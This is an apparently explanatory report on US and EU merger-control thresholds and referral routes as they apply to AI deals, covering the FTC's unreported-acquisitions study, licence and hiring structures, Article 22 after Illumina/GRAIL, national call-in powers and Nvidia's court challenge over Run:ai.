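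In either case the agency must persuade a federal judge. The Justice Department has always worked this way, but the FTC also has its own administrative tribunal. The FTC used to ask a court only for a preliminary injunction, which kept the companies apart until the tribunal could hear the full case. The tribunal seldom heard it, because the side that lost in court usually gave up or appealed, according to an article on Mondaq.

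The FTC changed its approach in December 2025, when it asked a court in New York for a permanent injunction to stop the German company Henkel, which makes Loctite adhesives, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails for $725 million. The judge granted it on 14 August 2026 after a seven-day trial, and the FTC said it no longer needed to continue such cases before its tribunal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has committed it to challenging deals only in federal court, according to MLex's *US FTC chairman commits to bringing deal challenges only in federal courts*. Companies get a final answer sooner this way, but the FTC has to prove its whole case at one trial, whereas before it had to show only that it was likely to succeed.

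The European Commission decides the case itself and needs to convince a court only if the companies appeal, while an American agency needs to convince a court before it can stop a deal. A deal that the Commission prohibits has usually collapsed long before judges rule on the appeal. General Electric waited almost four and a half years for its judgment on Honeywell. The Henkel case took eight months from complaint to ruling, and Henkel could still have bought Liquid Nails if it had won.

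This also affects settlements. The Commission can accept a remedy on its own authority, but when the Justice Department settles a merger lawsuit, as it did over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE's) purchase of Juniper Networks, a judge must review whether the settlement is in the public interest.

However, a cleared deal is safer from later challenge in Europe. The Commission issues a clearance decision, which it can revoke only in limited cases, such as when the companies gave it false information. The American agencies normally just let the waiting period end, and keep the right to sue later.

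### Acquisitions that nobody reported

The FTC has tried to find out how many acquisitions by the largest technology companies go unreported under this system. In February 2020 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the deals they had completed from 2010 to 2019 without an HSR filing. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for research as well as enforcement. Its staff checked the answers against four commercial databases.

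The five companies listed 819 transactions, including 101 "hiring events" and 91 purchases of patents. Staff set aside these two groups and the smallest deals, and focused on the 616 worth at least $1 million each. Of these, 65% were worth less than $25 million. Between 39% and 48% of the targets were less than five years old, depending on which database's founding dates are used.

However, 94 of the 616 deals were above the size-of-transaction threshold for their year. The FTC did not report why each went unfiled, noting only that a deal of that size might fail the size-of-person test or qualify for an exemption. The exemption for foreign companies can explain at most 31 of the deals, since the other 63 targets were American. About 90% of the 94 gave the buyer control, so exemptions for small passive stakes cannot explain many either. Some targets probably had too few assets to meet the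 size-of-person test, like the start-up in the example above.

In 79% of the deals, the buyer promised founders and key employees deferred or conditional pay, but adding the part of this pay that was separate from the price would have lifted only nine more deals over the threshold. Adding the targets' debts would have lifted three.

FTC Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rohit Chopra concluded that the agencies should read the filing rules differently and that Congress might need to change the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions* (2021). The study does not settle whether those changes are needed, because the FTC did not examine whether any of the deals harmed competition. The FTC also published only combined figures to protect confidential information, so outsiders cannot check particular deals. The study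 does establish that the agencies had no advance notice of hundreds of purchases by five companies that already worried them.

The study is a poor guide to recent AI deals. It ends in 2019 and leaves out Nvidia. It counts a hiring event only if the buyer hired at least a quarter of a company's or team's non-sales staff within a year. Its licence category covers only exclusive licences, and the five companies reported just eight. Any payments for non-exclusive licences would not appear.

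### Which licences count as buying an asset

A non-exclusive licence needs no filing, whatever its price. The HSR Act covers acquisitions of shares, controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, and assets, so a licence needs a filing only if it amounts to buying an asset. That depends on what the owner can still do with the technology after granting the licence.

Under the traditional test, a patent licence is exclusive if only the licensee, and not even the owner, may "make, use and sell" the product. In 2005 FTC staff confirmed that an exclusive licence is an asset even if it lasts for a limited period and covers a single field of use. If the agreement still allows the owner to manufacture the product, the licence is non-exclusive, even if the owner has no plans to do so.

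Exclusive rights to market and distribute a product, without the right to make it, are not an asset under this test. FTC staff said in a 2008 answer that an exclusive right to sell a product under a trademark is not an asset either, even when combined with copyright licences. A trademark licence counts only if it transfers every right in the trademark, as a sale would.

The contract's label does not decide whether a licence counts as exclusive. In 2009 FTC staff agreed with a lawyer that a technology licence should count as non-exclusive although the contract called it "exclusive". A nominally non-exclusive licence can also count as exclusive. HSF Kramer gives the example of a licensor that grants one and then dissolves, leaving nobody else to use the technology.

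In 2013 the FTC widened the test for pharmaceutical patents only. Drug companies often license a patent exclusively but keep the right to manufacture the drug for the licensee. Under the old test, keeping that right made the licence non-exclusive. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2013) introduced a test of whether the licensee receives "all commercially significant rights". A patent owner can transfer those rights while keeping limited manufacturing rights. AI companies remain under the old test.

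Suppose a developer licenses an AI model to a cloud company for $600 million. If only the cloud company, and not even the developer, may use the model in health care for the next three years, the licence looks like an asset and the companies may have to file. If the developer may keep using the model in health care, the companies need not file, whatever the price. The staff's answers apply here only by analogy, because they mostly concern patents, while copyright and trade secrets protect much of an AI model.

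Hiring people doesn't require a filing either, so in December 2025 Nvidia could pay the chip start-up Groq $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hire many of its key employees without notifying anyone under the Act.

Rule 801.90 requires the agencies to disregard any arrangement that companies adopt to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the deal. In 2016 Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for options on its medical-equipment business, while a company created for the deal held the voting shares. Canon did not file until it was about to exercise the options. The agencies treated the arrangement as a purchase that Canon had already made, and Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty.

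After that case, FTC staff suggested asking whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Under that test, a buyer that chose a licence because it could not wait for a review might be in trouble. HSF Kramer disagrees, arguing that companies may structure a deal so that no filing is due, as long as the structure is real, and that the agencies have won penalties only where it was a disguise. The precedents support this. Canon ended up owning the business, whereas Groq still exists and can license its technology to others.

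The agencies may change the rules instead of interpreting this one more broadly. The FTC and the Justice Department said in their joint *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (March 2026) that they were considering whether to cover mass hires and certain non-exclusive licences. They were concerned about deals that leave the start-up "intact but not competitively viable".

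## The European Union's turnover thresholds

Whether a deal must be filed in the United States depends first on its price, but in the EU it depends only on the companies' turnover. The Council of the European Union set the turnover thresholds in Article 1 of the EU Merger Regulation. A deal that meets them must be notified to the European Commission, even if it is plainly harmless.

### The two tests

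There are two tests, and a deal needs to meet only one. The main test has two conditions:

- the companies' combined worldwide turnover is more than €5 billion; and
- at least two of the companies each have an EU turnover of more than €250 million.

The alternative test has lower limits but more conditions:

- the companies' combined worldwide turnover is more than €2.5 billion;
- at least two of the companies each have an EU turnover of more than €100 million;
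- in each of at least three member states, the companies' combined turnover is more than €100 million; and
- in each of those same three states, at least two of the companies each have a turnover of more than €25 million.

The alternative test is meant for mid-sized deals that would otherwise need filings in several countries. Both tests make an exception for deals in which each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, because such deals are mainly a national matter. The exception does not apply if, for example, the buyer makes 80% of its EU turnover in Germany and the target makes 80% in France.

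All of a company's sales count, including those unrelated to the competition concern. A developer with €300 million of EU sales in accounting software can meet the main test even if the buyer only wants its unreleased AI model, while a developer with only that model cannot because it has no sales.

When one company buys another, "at least two of the companies" means the buyer and the target. A deal therefore fails both tests if the target has EU sales of €100 million or less, however large the buyer is. Hugging Face would have to earn most of its worldwide revenue in the EU to exceed that amount.

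The result can change if two large companies take joint control of a start-up. Each counts separately, so the two can meet the main test even if the start-up sells nothing in Europe. They cannot avoid this by setting up an empty company to make the purchase, because the European Commission (2008) states in its notice on jurisdiction that it will count the parents individually instead.

### Whose sales count, and from which year

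The Commission counts the sales of the buyer's whole group. The group includes every company in which the buyer holds more than half of the capital or votes, can appoint more than half of the board, or has the right to manage the business. The Commission counts all of a subsidiary's sales even if the group owns only 51% of it. It normally splits a joint venture's sales equally among the companies that control it.

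On the seller's side, only the turnover of the business being sold counts. To keep companies from splitting a purchase into pieces that each fall below the thresholds, the regulation treats several purchases between the same buyer and seller within two years as one deal.

The figures normally come from the latest audited accounts, converted into euros at the average exchange rate for that year. For a fast-growing AI company, the choice of year can decide whether a deal meets the thresholds. Suppose an American developer had EU sales of €80 million in 2024 and €400 million in 2025, and agreed to a takeover in February 2026. If auditors had not yet approved the 2025 accounts, the Commission would normally use the 2024 figures, and the deal would fail both tests. It may use the newer figures if the business has changed significantly and permanently, particularly if the company's board has approved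 the final draft of the 2025 accounts.

The Commission also adjusts the accounts for businesses that either company has bought or sold since the date of the accounts, but generally only once those deals have closed. Money from investors is not turnover because it does not come from sales, so a start-up that has raised €2 billion may have no turnover.

### Cloud services, subscriptions and chips

The EU counts turnover where the customer is located, so the monthly fee a subscriber in France pays for an American chatbot is French turnover, even if the model runs on a server in Virginia.

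The Commission's underlying principle is that turnover belongs where suppliers compete for the customer, and cloud companies compete for a French customer in France. A cloud company might still argue that its revenue belongs where its servers are, because that is where it provides the computing. It could cite an exception in the notice for phone calls. When a European phone company pays an American network to complete a call to the United States, the Commission places that revenue in the United States, where the network provides the service.

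Audited accounts often lack a breakdown of sales by country, so the Commission relies on the best figures the companies can provide.

It is unclear whether a developer should count the full price of a subscription sold through an app store or only what it receives after the store's commission. An intermediary's turnover is only its commission, even if it bills the customer for the full price. For the seller, the European Commission gives two examples that support different answers. A tour operator counts the full price of a holiday sold through a travel agent, because the agent is part of the operator's distribution network. A television channel counts only what it receives after the media agency's commission, because the advertiser chose the agency.

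An app store looks more like the travel agent, though the notice does not cover app stores. Whether the store's share counts toward the developer's turnover could decide a case. A developer whose EU subscribers pay €260 million a year before tax, all through a store that keeps 30%, has a turnover of €260 million if that share counts and €182 million if it doesn't, and only the first is above the €250 million threshold.

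When chips are sold through a distributor, the location of the chip maker's turnover depends on whether the distributor buys them. A distributor that buys chips and resells them is normally not an intermediary. The chip maker's customer is then the distributor, and under the delivery rule the turnover probably belongs to the country where the distributor receives the chips. If a distributor in Singapore resells them to German data centres, the chip maker may have no German turnover from those chips. If the distributor only arranges the sale for a commission and the maker ships directly to Germany, the full price counts as the maker's German turnover.

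### An example

Suppose an American software company wants to buy an American AI developer. Neither has an office in Europe, and both sell only over the internet. Their annual turnover, in millions of euros, is as follows. The last column shows the developer with half the EU turnover.

| | Buyer | Developer | Developer with half the EU sales |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worldwide | 6,000 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
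| EU | 900 | 300 | 150 |
| Germany | 250 | 90 | 45 |
| France | 200 | 70 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 110 | 40 | 20 |
| Other member states, total | 340 | 100 | 50 |

With the original figures, the deal meets the main test. Combined worldwide turnover is €7.2 billion, and each company has more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Neither makes close to two-thirds of its EU sales in one country, so the companies must notify the Commission.

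With half the EU sales, the developer falls below €250 million and the deal fails the main test. It meets most of the alternative test, since combined worldwide turnover is €7.05 billion and each company has more than €100 million in the EU. But the developer has more than €25 million in only two member states, Germany and France, and the test requires three. It has €20 million in the Netherlands and is assumed to have no more than €15 million in any other member state. The deal therefore fails this test too, and the companies do not have to notify the Commission.

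If the developer's Dutch sales were €26 million, the deal would meet the alternative test. So an extra €6 million in Dutch subscription sales can determine whether the Commission reviews a deal between two companies with worldwide sales of more than €7 billion.

### What follows when a deal meets a test

If a deal meets either test, the companies must notify the Commission and may not close before clearance (the standstill obligation). They can file before signing if they show a good-faith intention to reach an agreement. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for giving misleading information in the filing. In a public bid, the buyer may acquire shares before clearance if it notifies the Commission without delay and does not vote them. The Commission can also waive the standstill obligation in individual cases.

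The companies also benefit from making one filing in Brussels instead of what might have been several national ones, because member states cannot apply their own merger law to the deal. This is known as the one-stop shop principle.

A member state can ask the Commission to send a case back if the deal threatens competition in a distinct market within its territory. It must ask within 15 working days of receiving its copy of the notification. A distinct market would be hard to show for many AI products, because developers across Europe use the same models and tools. Member states can still act to protect other interests, such as public security and media plurality, so one could object to an AI deal on security grounds while the Commission examines competition.

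The one-stop shop no longer covers the UK. Since 1 January 2021, the CMA has been able to investigate a deal at the same time as the Commission, according to Ashurst's *EU merger control*.

### Should the EU also look at the price?

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 started a long debate about the thresholds, because Facebook paid $19 billion for a company whose turnover was too small to meet them. The Commission reviewed the deal only because Facebook asked for a referral, and it cleared the deal without conditions. In 2016 the Commission began to examine whether it needed a threshold based on the price of a deal.

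Tzanaki's *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control* calls the thresholds an "almost impermeable barrier" to reviewing purchases of small companies. Several Commission cases support this. In each, the Commission found a competition problem in a market where one company had few or no sales, often because its product was still in development. It could review those deals only because the companies had enough turnover from other products.

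The European Commission's *Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects of EU merger control* (2021) reported the results of the inquiry. Sixty-one of the 98 respondents to the Commission's consultation saw no significant gap. They warned that a price test would add paperwork and discourage investment in start-ups. They also argued that a deal's price is hard to calculate and that a high price does not show that the deal threatens competition.

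Commission staff looked for deals that the thresholds had missed. Between 2015 and 2019 there were more than 3,500 deals worth over €1 billion, and the Commission reviewed between 10% and 13% of them. Many of the rest had no connection with Europe. Staff took a closer look at 744 deals, choosing those with a high price relative to sales and those in the digital and pharmaceutical sectors. Of these, 191 were mergers with a European link and effects across borders, and 87 of the 191 might have merited a review. That is about 17 a year, including eight or nine digital deals. Staff relied on public information and did not establish that any of the 87 was harmful.

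A price test would also have missed many purchases by the largest technology companies. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made only six acquisitions worth more than €1 billion in those five years. Staff cited Facebook's purchase of Giphy as a deal that might have deserved a review but would have fallen below a €1 billion threshold.

A lower threshold would catch more of these deals, but also more harmless ones. Germany introduced a transaction value threshold in 2017, and companies filed 28 deals under it in the first three years. Nine turned out not to need a filing, and the authority cleared the other 19 in the first phase. In Austria, none of the 53 deals filed under a similar rule by the end of 2020 led to an in-depth investigation. The Commission thought it too early to draw firm conclusions from either country.

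A deal's price also does not show whether the deal has any connection to Europe, so an EU test based on price would need a second condition, such as a minimum number of European users. A condition requiring sales or assets in Europe would probably not have covered the WhatsApp acquisition, because WhatsApp had very little turnover and no assets there.

The Commission accepted that the thresholds missed some important deals, but concluded that the lack of a price test was not the main reason. It preferred to rely on referrals, which had already brought it Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox and Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a code-sharing platform. It decided to encourage member states to also refer deals below their own thresholds under Article 22, according to the evaluation and AZTN's *Commission announces evaluation results and follow-up measures* (2021), a notice from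 the Croatian competition authority.

This reasoning is weaker now that the Court of Justice has ruled out that use of Article 22 in *Illumina/GRAIL*. Prices have also changed, and Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face would exceed even the €5 billion threshold that the German Monopolies Commission, an expert body, proposed for the EU in 2015. The evidence from 2015 to 2019 still shows that most expensive deals are harmless, but it is a poor guide to how many AI companies with small sales a price test would catch today.

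The Commission's 2026 rewrite of its merger guidelines does not change the thresholds. When Teresa Ribera announced the draft on 29 April, she said, "We don't change the regulation" (Agence Europe, *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation*, 2026). The guidelines cover how the Commission assesses a deal once it has jurisdiction. *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* (Meyring, Hoolihan and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials are already applying the new approach to live cases.

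The Commission plans to change a threshold in a separate regime, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers deals by companies that receive support from governments outside the EU. *EU's FSR notification threshold could rise to €600m, official says* (Boyce, 2026) reports that the threshold would rise by 20%, so fewer companies would have to file.

A transaction value threshold would be harder to introduce than a change to the alternative test, which the Council can revise by a qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission. The regulation has no such procedure for the main test. Adding a new kind of test would probably mean amending the regulation itself, which rests mainly on a treaty article that requires every member state to agree.

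## The European routes for deals below the thresholds

A deal that fails the EU's turnover tests can still reach the European Commission through a referral. The companies can request one under Article 4(5) of the EU Merger Regulation if at least three member states could review the deal under their own laws. Each of those states has 15 working days to object, and a single objection keeps the deal with the national authorities. Microsoft used this route when it bought GitHub. The route replaces several national filings with one, so it doesn't help companies that don't have to file anywhere. The important rule for those companies is Article 22, which lets member states refer a deal to the Commission without the companies' consent.

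### Article 22 step by step

Legislators wrote Article 22 for countries with no merger control of their own. Lawyers called it the Dutch clause because the Netherlands had no merger law when the first EU merger regulation appeared in 1989. Under the current text, one or more member states may ask the Commission to examine any concentration below the EU thresholds (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004). The Commission cannot take such a case on its own initiative, but it can tell a member state that a deal seems to qualify and invite a request.

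The deal must affect trade between member states, and it must threaten to significantly affect competition within the territory of the states making the request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Notice on Case Referral in respect of concentrations* (2005), a deal meets the first condition if it could have some discernible influence on the pattern of trade between member states. A deal involving an online service with customers across Europe nearly always could. For the second condition, the state needs a preliminary analysis that shows a real risk of significant harm to competition, but it doesn't have to prove the harm.

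The state must send its request within 15 working days of receiving the companies' notification. If its law requires no notification, the period starts when someone has "made known" the deal to it. Companies and authorities have disputed the meaning of that phrase in court. The Commission then informs the other member states, which have 15 working days to join. After that, the Commission has ten working days to decide whether to take the case, and if it misses the deadline, the request counts as accepted. These steps can take 40 working days, or about eight weeks, before the Commission's own review starts. National review periods are paused in the meantime.

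Once the Commission has told the companies about the request, they may not close the deal, even if the Commission has not yet decided whether to take the case. If they have already closed, this standstill obligation does not apply, but the Commission can still examine the deal and order the buyer to undo it.

States that make or join a request give up the right to apply their own merger law to the deal, but other states keep that right. If France and Italy refer an American cloud company's purchase of an American AI developer, and Germany chooses to review the deal under its own law, the companies face the Commission and the German authority at the same time. The Commission acts on behalf of France and Italy, so it looks mainly at the effects there, but a prohibition would stop the whole deal.

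### Illumina and Grail

The most important Article 22 case involved two American companies. Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and Grail, which Illumina had founded and then spun off, was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. On 21 September 2020 they announced that Illumina would buy Grail for about $8 billion. Grail had no turnover in the EU or anywhere else, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of any member state, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024).

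The Commission had long discouraged states from referring deals that they could not review themselves. It was reversing that policy when it received a complaint about Illumina, and in February 2021 it invited the member states to refer the deal. France did so in March, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined. Iceland and Norway are outside the EU but can join requests under the European Economic Area agreement. None of the six had the power to review the deal under its own law. The Commission accepted the case on 19 April 2021, according to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024).

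The Commission was concerned about foreclosure. Other companies developing cancer tests depended on Illumina's machines. Once Illumina owned Grail, it would have a reason to charge them more, supply them late or refuse to supply them. Illumina offered long-term supply terms, but the Commission doubted that they would work in practice and prohibited the deal on 6 September 2022.

Illumina had already closed its purchase of Grail in August 2021, during the investigation, and promised to run Grail separately. In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million for closing before the investigation ended, close to the maximum of 10% of its turnover, and fined Grail a symbolic €1,000. According to the Commission, Illumina had compared the possible fine with the fee it would owe Grail if the purchase fell through, and had chosen to risk the fine. In October 2023 the Commission ordered Illumina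 to undo the purchase.

The FTC also opposed the merger, challenging it in March 2021 and ordering Illumina to divest Grail in April 2023. In December 2023 a US appeals court found that substantial evidence supported most of the FTC's case, but sent the matter back because the FTC had applied the wrong legal standard to Illumina's supply offer. Illumina then announced that it would divest Grail, and did so in June 2024.

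Illumina had meanwhile challenged the referral itself. The EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022, calling Article 22 a "corrective mechanism" that let the Commission control all mergers with significant effects on competition in the EU. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the case. According to *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024), an analysis by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the Court of Justice used the same four methods of interpretation as the General Court but reached the opposite conclusion.

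The Court of Justice looked at the purpose of Article 22 because it did not think the words "any concentration", which seem to favour the Commission, settled the question. Article 22 protects states that have no merger control, and spares companies several national reviews of one deal when the Commission is better placed to examine it. Neither purpose applies to a state that has merger rules and has decided not to apply them to deals this small. The regulation also has its own procedure for revising the thresholds, so the Commission could not use referrals to get round them.

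The court gave most weight to predictability. Companies must be able to work out easily whether they need a review, which authority will carry it out and what the procedure is. Illumina could not, because it had no duty to file anywhere in Europe and learned more than five months after announcing the deal that the Commission might stop it. The court did not dispute that harmful deals can fall below the thresholds, but it left that problem to the EU's legislators and the member states, who can each change their own rules.

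The Commission withdrew its 2021 guidance on such referrals and its decisions against Illumina and Grail, including the prohibition and the fines. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024) observed that the judgment came too late for the deal because Grail was already independent again. The judgment also ended the seven referral requests about Microsoft and Inflection.

### Luxembourg, the brewer and the 15 days

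After *Illumina/GRAIL*, a member state without merger control can still refer a deal of any size to the Commission, and Luxembourg is the only such state. Its authority had asked the Commission in February 2024 to examine a plan by Brasserie Nationale, a local brewer, to buy the drinks wholesaler Boissons Heintz through a subsidiary. The concern was that foreign brewers would lose access to the Luxembourg market. The Commission accepted the request, and the brewer sued, mainly because it thought the request had come too late.

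Brasserie Nationale had told the authority about its plan on 22 December 2023 and again on 10 January 2024. If the 15 working days had started on 10 January, they would have run out on 31 January, a week before the request. The Commission counted from 17 January instead, so the request on 7 February came on the last possible day.

The General Court sided with the Commission on 2 July 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Merger control* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, a company makes a deal known only by actively sending the authority enough information to judge whether the deal meets the conditions of Article 22. News of the deal is not enough, and the authority has no duty to seek more information. MLex's *More details published in Luxembourg brewer's challenge of EU M&A review* (2025) reports that Brasserie Nationale appealed in August 2025, again disputing the deadline.

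The ruling matters for much larger buyers. A press release about a takeover will not start the time limit for a referral, however many newspapers report it. Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that companies that want certainty have to send authorities the information themselves. Doing so may draw an authority's attention to a deal it would otherwise have ignored, but a company that keeps quiet could face a referral much later.

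Three bills that reached Luxembourg's parliament on 2 December 2026 would, among other things, require the competition authority's approval for certain mergers, according to Paperjam's *Fusions, cartels et coups bas dans le viseur du législateur*. If they pass, Luxembourg, like every other member state, will presumably be able to refer only deals that its own law covers.

### National call-in powers

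Because of *Illumina/GRAIL*, the Commission turned to states whose law lets them call in small deals for review at their own discretion. Early in 2025 Weil's *Catch me if you can* listed eight such states: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. The Commission has been encouraging others to do the same. By June 2026 nine states had call-in powers and another 12 were due to get them in the coming years, according to Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority, quoted in Boyce (2026), *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*. That would bring the total to 21 of the EU's 27 members.

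Italy has had its power since August 2022. Its authority can demand notification of a deal below the ordinary thresholds if:

- the deal meets one of Italy's two turnover thresholds, or the companies' combined worldwide turnover is more than €5 billion;
- the authority sees concrete risks to competition in Italy or a substantial part of it, taking into account the effects on small, innovative companies; and
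- no more than six months have passed since closing.

The companies then have 30 days to notify. Each of the largest American technology companies has more than €5 billion in turnover on its own, so its purchases of start-ups meet the size condition. The target needs no Italian sales. Whether such a buyer must notify therefore depends on whether the authority sees a concrete risk, which the buyer cannot calculate from its accounts.

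Other states have narrower versions of the power. Sweden's authority can normally use it only if the companies' combined Swedish turnover exceeds one billion kronor. Denmark's authority can use it only if their combined Danish turnover is at least 50 million kroner, and it generally has three months to act after the deal is signed or announced. In a public consultation in January 2025, the French authority proposed either a power with numerical and qualitative criteria or a duty on companies with significant market power to report their deals. The Dutch authority considered a power for cases where one company has a turnover of perhaps €30 million and the other has none.

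Gray called the powers "pro-business" because Ireland and other countries introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. The powers let an authority pick out the few small deals that worry it, so it can stop checking the many other small deals. Ireland reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025, and Gray expected its new thresholds, which took effect on 1 July 2026, to cut that number by about half.

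So far authorities have made little use of their call-in powers. Gray said that, apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine states had each called in only one merger. The risk of a call-in is therefore low for an ordinary company buying a small rival. It is higher for a dominant AI company buying an important supplier, because deals like that led governments to create these powers.

### Germany and Austria: the price of the deal

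Germany and Austria instead look at what the buyer pays. Both still require a certain amount of turnover, but the target can have almost none. The table gives each country's conditions, with the German turnover figures in force since 2021.

| | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the deal | more than €400 million | more than €200 million |
| Combined worldwide turnover | more than €500 million | more than €300 million |
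| Turnover in the country | one company more than €50 million, and no other more than €17.5 million | combined, more than €15 million |
| Target's activity in the country | substantial | substantial |

A company that meets all the conditions must file and wait for clearance, as under an ordinary threshold. Unlike a call-in, this duty doesn't depend on whether the authority expects harm.

Three of the four conditions are numbers that a company can look up. The fourth, substantial domestic operations, is harder to apply, but it keeps the two countries from reviewing every expensive deal in the world. Under the authorities' joint guidance, the target's activity must take place in the country and relate to a market there. For a free online service, the authorities look at the number of users, such as monthly users in Germany. For a company whose product is still in development, they may look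 at where it does its research. If a target charges normal prices for an established product, its turnover is a fair measure of its market position, and a German turnover below €17.5 million suggests that its operations in Germany are not substantial.

Suppose an American cloud company pays €2 billion for an American platform with German turnover of €4 million. If the platform sells only mature business software, the deal probably falls outside the German test. But if most of its users pay nothing, and several hundred thousand of them are developers in Germany, turnover is a poor measure of the platform's importance and the companies would probably have to file.

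These tests also matter for referrals, because a state whose own law covers a deal can still refer it under Article 22 after *Illumina/GRAIL*. Adobe's attempt to buy Figma was referred this way. In September 2022 Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, agreed to pay about $20 billion for Figma, an American company whose online software lets teams design apps and websites together. The deal did not meet the EU thresholds, but Austria could review it under its own law and asked the Commission to take the case. More than a dozen other countries joined the request, and the Commission accepted it in February 2023.

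The Commission opened an in-depth investigation into Adobe's proposed acquisition of Figma in August 2023 and sent the companies its objections in November. It thought that Figma led the market for product design tools and that the deal would remove Adobe as a competitor there. It also thought that Figma might otherwise have grown into a rival to Adobe's image and drawing software. The CMA had reached similar provisional findings. The companies abandoned the merger on 18 December 2023, saying they saw no clear path to approval in Europe, and Adobe paid Figma a $1 billion termination fee.

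Austria could still make a referral today, but fewer countries could join it. In *Illumina/GRAIL*, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's acceptance of both France's referral request and other states' requests to join it. By that logic, each state that joins also needs its own power to review the deal.

### Nvidia and Run:ai

The Commission tried out call-in referrals within weeks of losing *Illumina/GRAIL*. Nvidia had agreed in April 2024 to buy Run:ai, whose software divides work among the GPUs in a data centre, for about $700 million. Run:ai is Israeli, but the same legal route is open for deals between two American companies. Run:ai's sales were negligible, and the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor Italy's. The Italian authority called in the deal, Nvidia notified it in Italy, and on 30 September 2024 Italy asked the Commission to take over. The Commission accepted on 31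 October.

Nvidia notified the Commission of its acquisition of Run:ai on 15 November, and the Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December, at the end of the first phase. EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* sets out the reasons. The two companies did not compete, but their products have to work together, so the Commission examined whether Nvidia might make its GPUs work badly with the software of Run:ai's rivals, or make Run:ai's software work badly with other companies' GPUs.

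The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant worldwide in the supply of separate GPUs for data centres, but had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to shut out rival software. Run:ai's competitors confirmed that widely used tools kept that software compatible. On the other risk, the Commission found that Run:ai did not have a significant position in its own market, and that customers could turn to similar products or write their own. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, criticised the decision as too lenient.

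Although the Commission had cleared the deal, Nvidia asked the General Court on 10 January 2025 to annul the Commission's decision to take the case. *Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) summarises its two arguments. Nvidia contends that the Commission broke the rule in *Illumina/GRAIL* by accepting a deal that was below every threshold and reached it only through "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". It also contends that Italy sent its request too late.

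Both sides can find support in *Illumina/GRAIL*. The Court of Justice objected to referrals by states that could not review the deal under their own law, and Italian law let Italy review this one. The Commission can also point to one purpose the court recognised, replacing several national reviews with one. Nvidia can answer that the court insisted on predictability, and that a buyer cannot predict whether an authority will see a concrete risk. It can add that a state could otherwise avoid the judgment by giving itself a vague power over every deal. Weil notes that the judgment did not expressly address call-in powers.

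The General Court let the Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, support Nvidia in the case, according to *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025). Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Spain support the Commission. Of these, only Italy and Latvia were on Weil's list of states with call-in powers, though France and the Netherlands were considering adopting them.

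The court heard the case on 11 and 12 March 2026. Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" by the Commission to extend its powers without new legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). Nvidia said the Commission's approach affected all its present and future transactions, which helps to explain why it sued over a deal it had been free to close. The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's call-in in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

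### What each outcome would mean

None of the possible outcomes would undo Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. They matter for later deals.

If the Commission wins on the main question, a single state with a call-in power will be able to refer a deal to it, provided the deal meets that state's conditions and those of Article 22. As more states adopt such powers, the Commission would have nearly the reach it had before *Illumina/GRAIL*. To judge whether a small deal was safe from review, buyers would have to follow the rules of about 20 authorities, each with its own conditions and deadlines.

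If Nvidia wins on this question, the call-in powers will survive, because the case concerns only what a state may do after using one. Italy could still have examined the Run:ai deal itself, but it could not have referred it to the Commission, and other states with the same power could have examined the deal too. Gray called the prospect of several national authorities reviewing the same deal at different times a "huge headache". A company that fights call-in referrals may therefore face several reviews instead of one, or none if the national authorities lack the staff or the will to take on a global deal.

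If the Commission lost, it could still accept referrals from Luxembourg and from states whose ordinary thresholds or price tests cover the deal. The reasoning would also matter, because a ruling against purely qualitative powers might not affect powers with firm numerical limits, and states could redraft their laws to fit. Weil expects a second loss to strengthen calls for amending the EU Merger Regulation, either with lower thresholds or with a version of Article 22 that expressly covers small deals.

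Nvidia could also win on the deadline argument alone. The referral would then be invalid, but authorities that act faster could still use this route. The Brasserie Nationale ruling makes such a win harder, because under it the deadline starts to run only when an authority has received full information.

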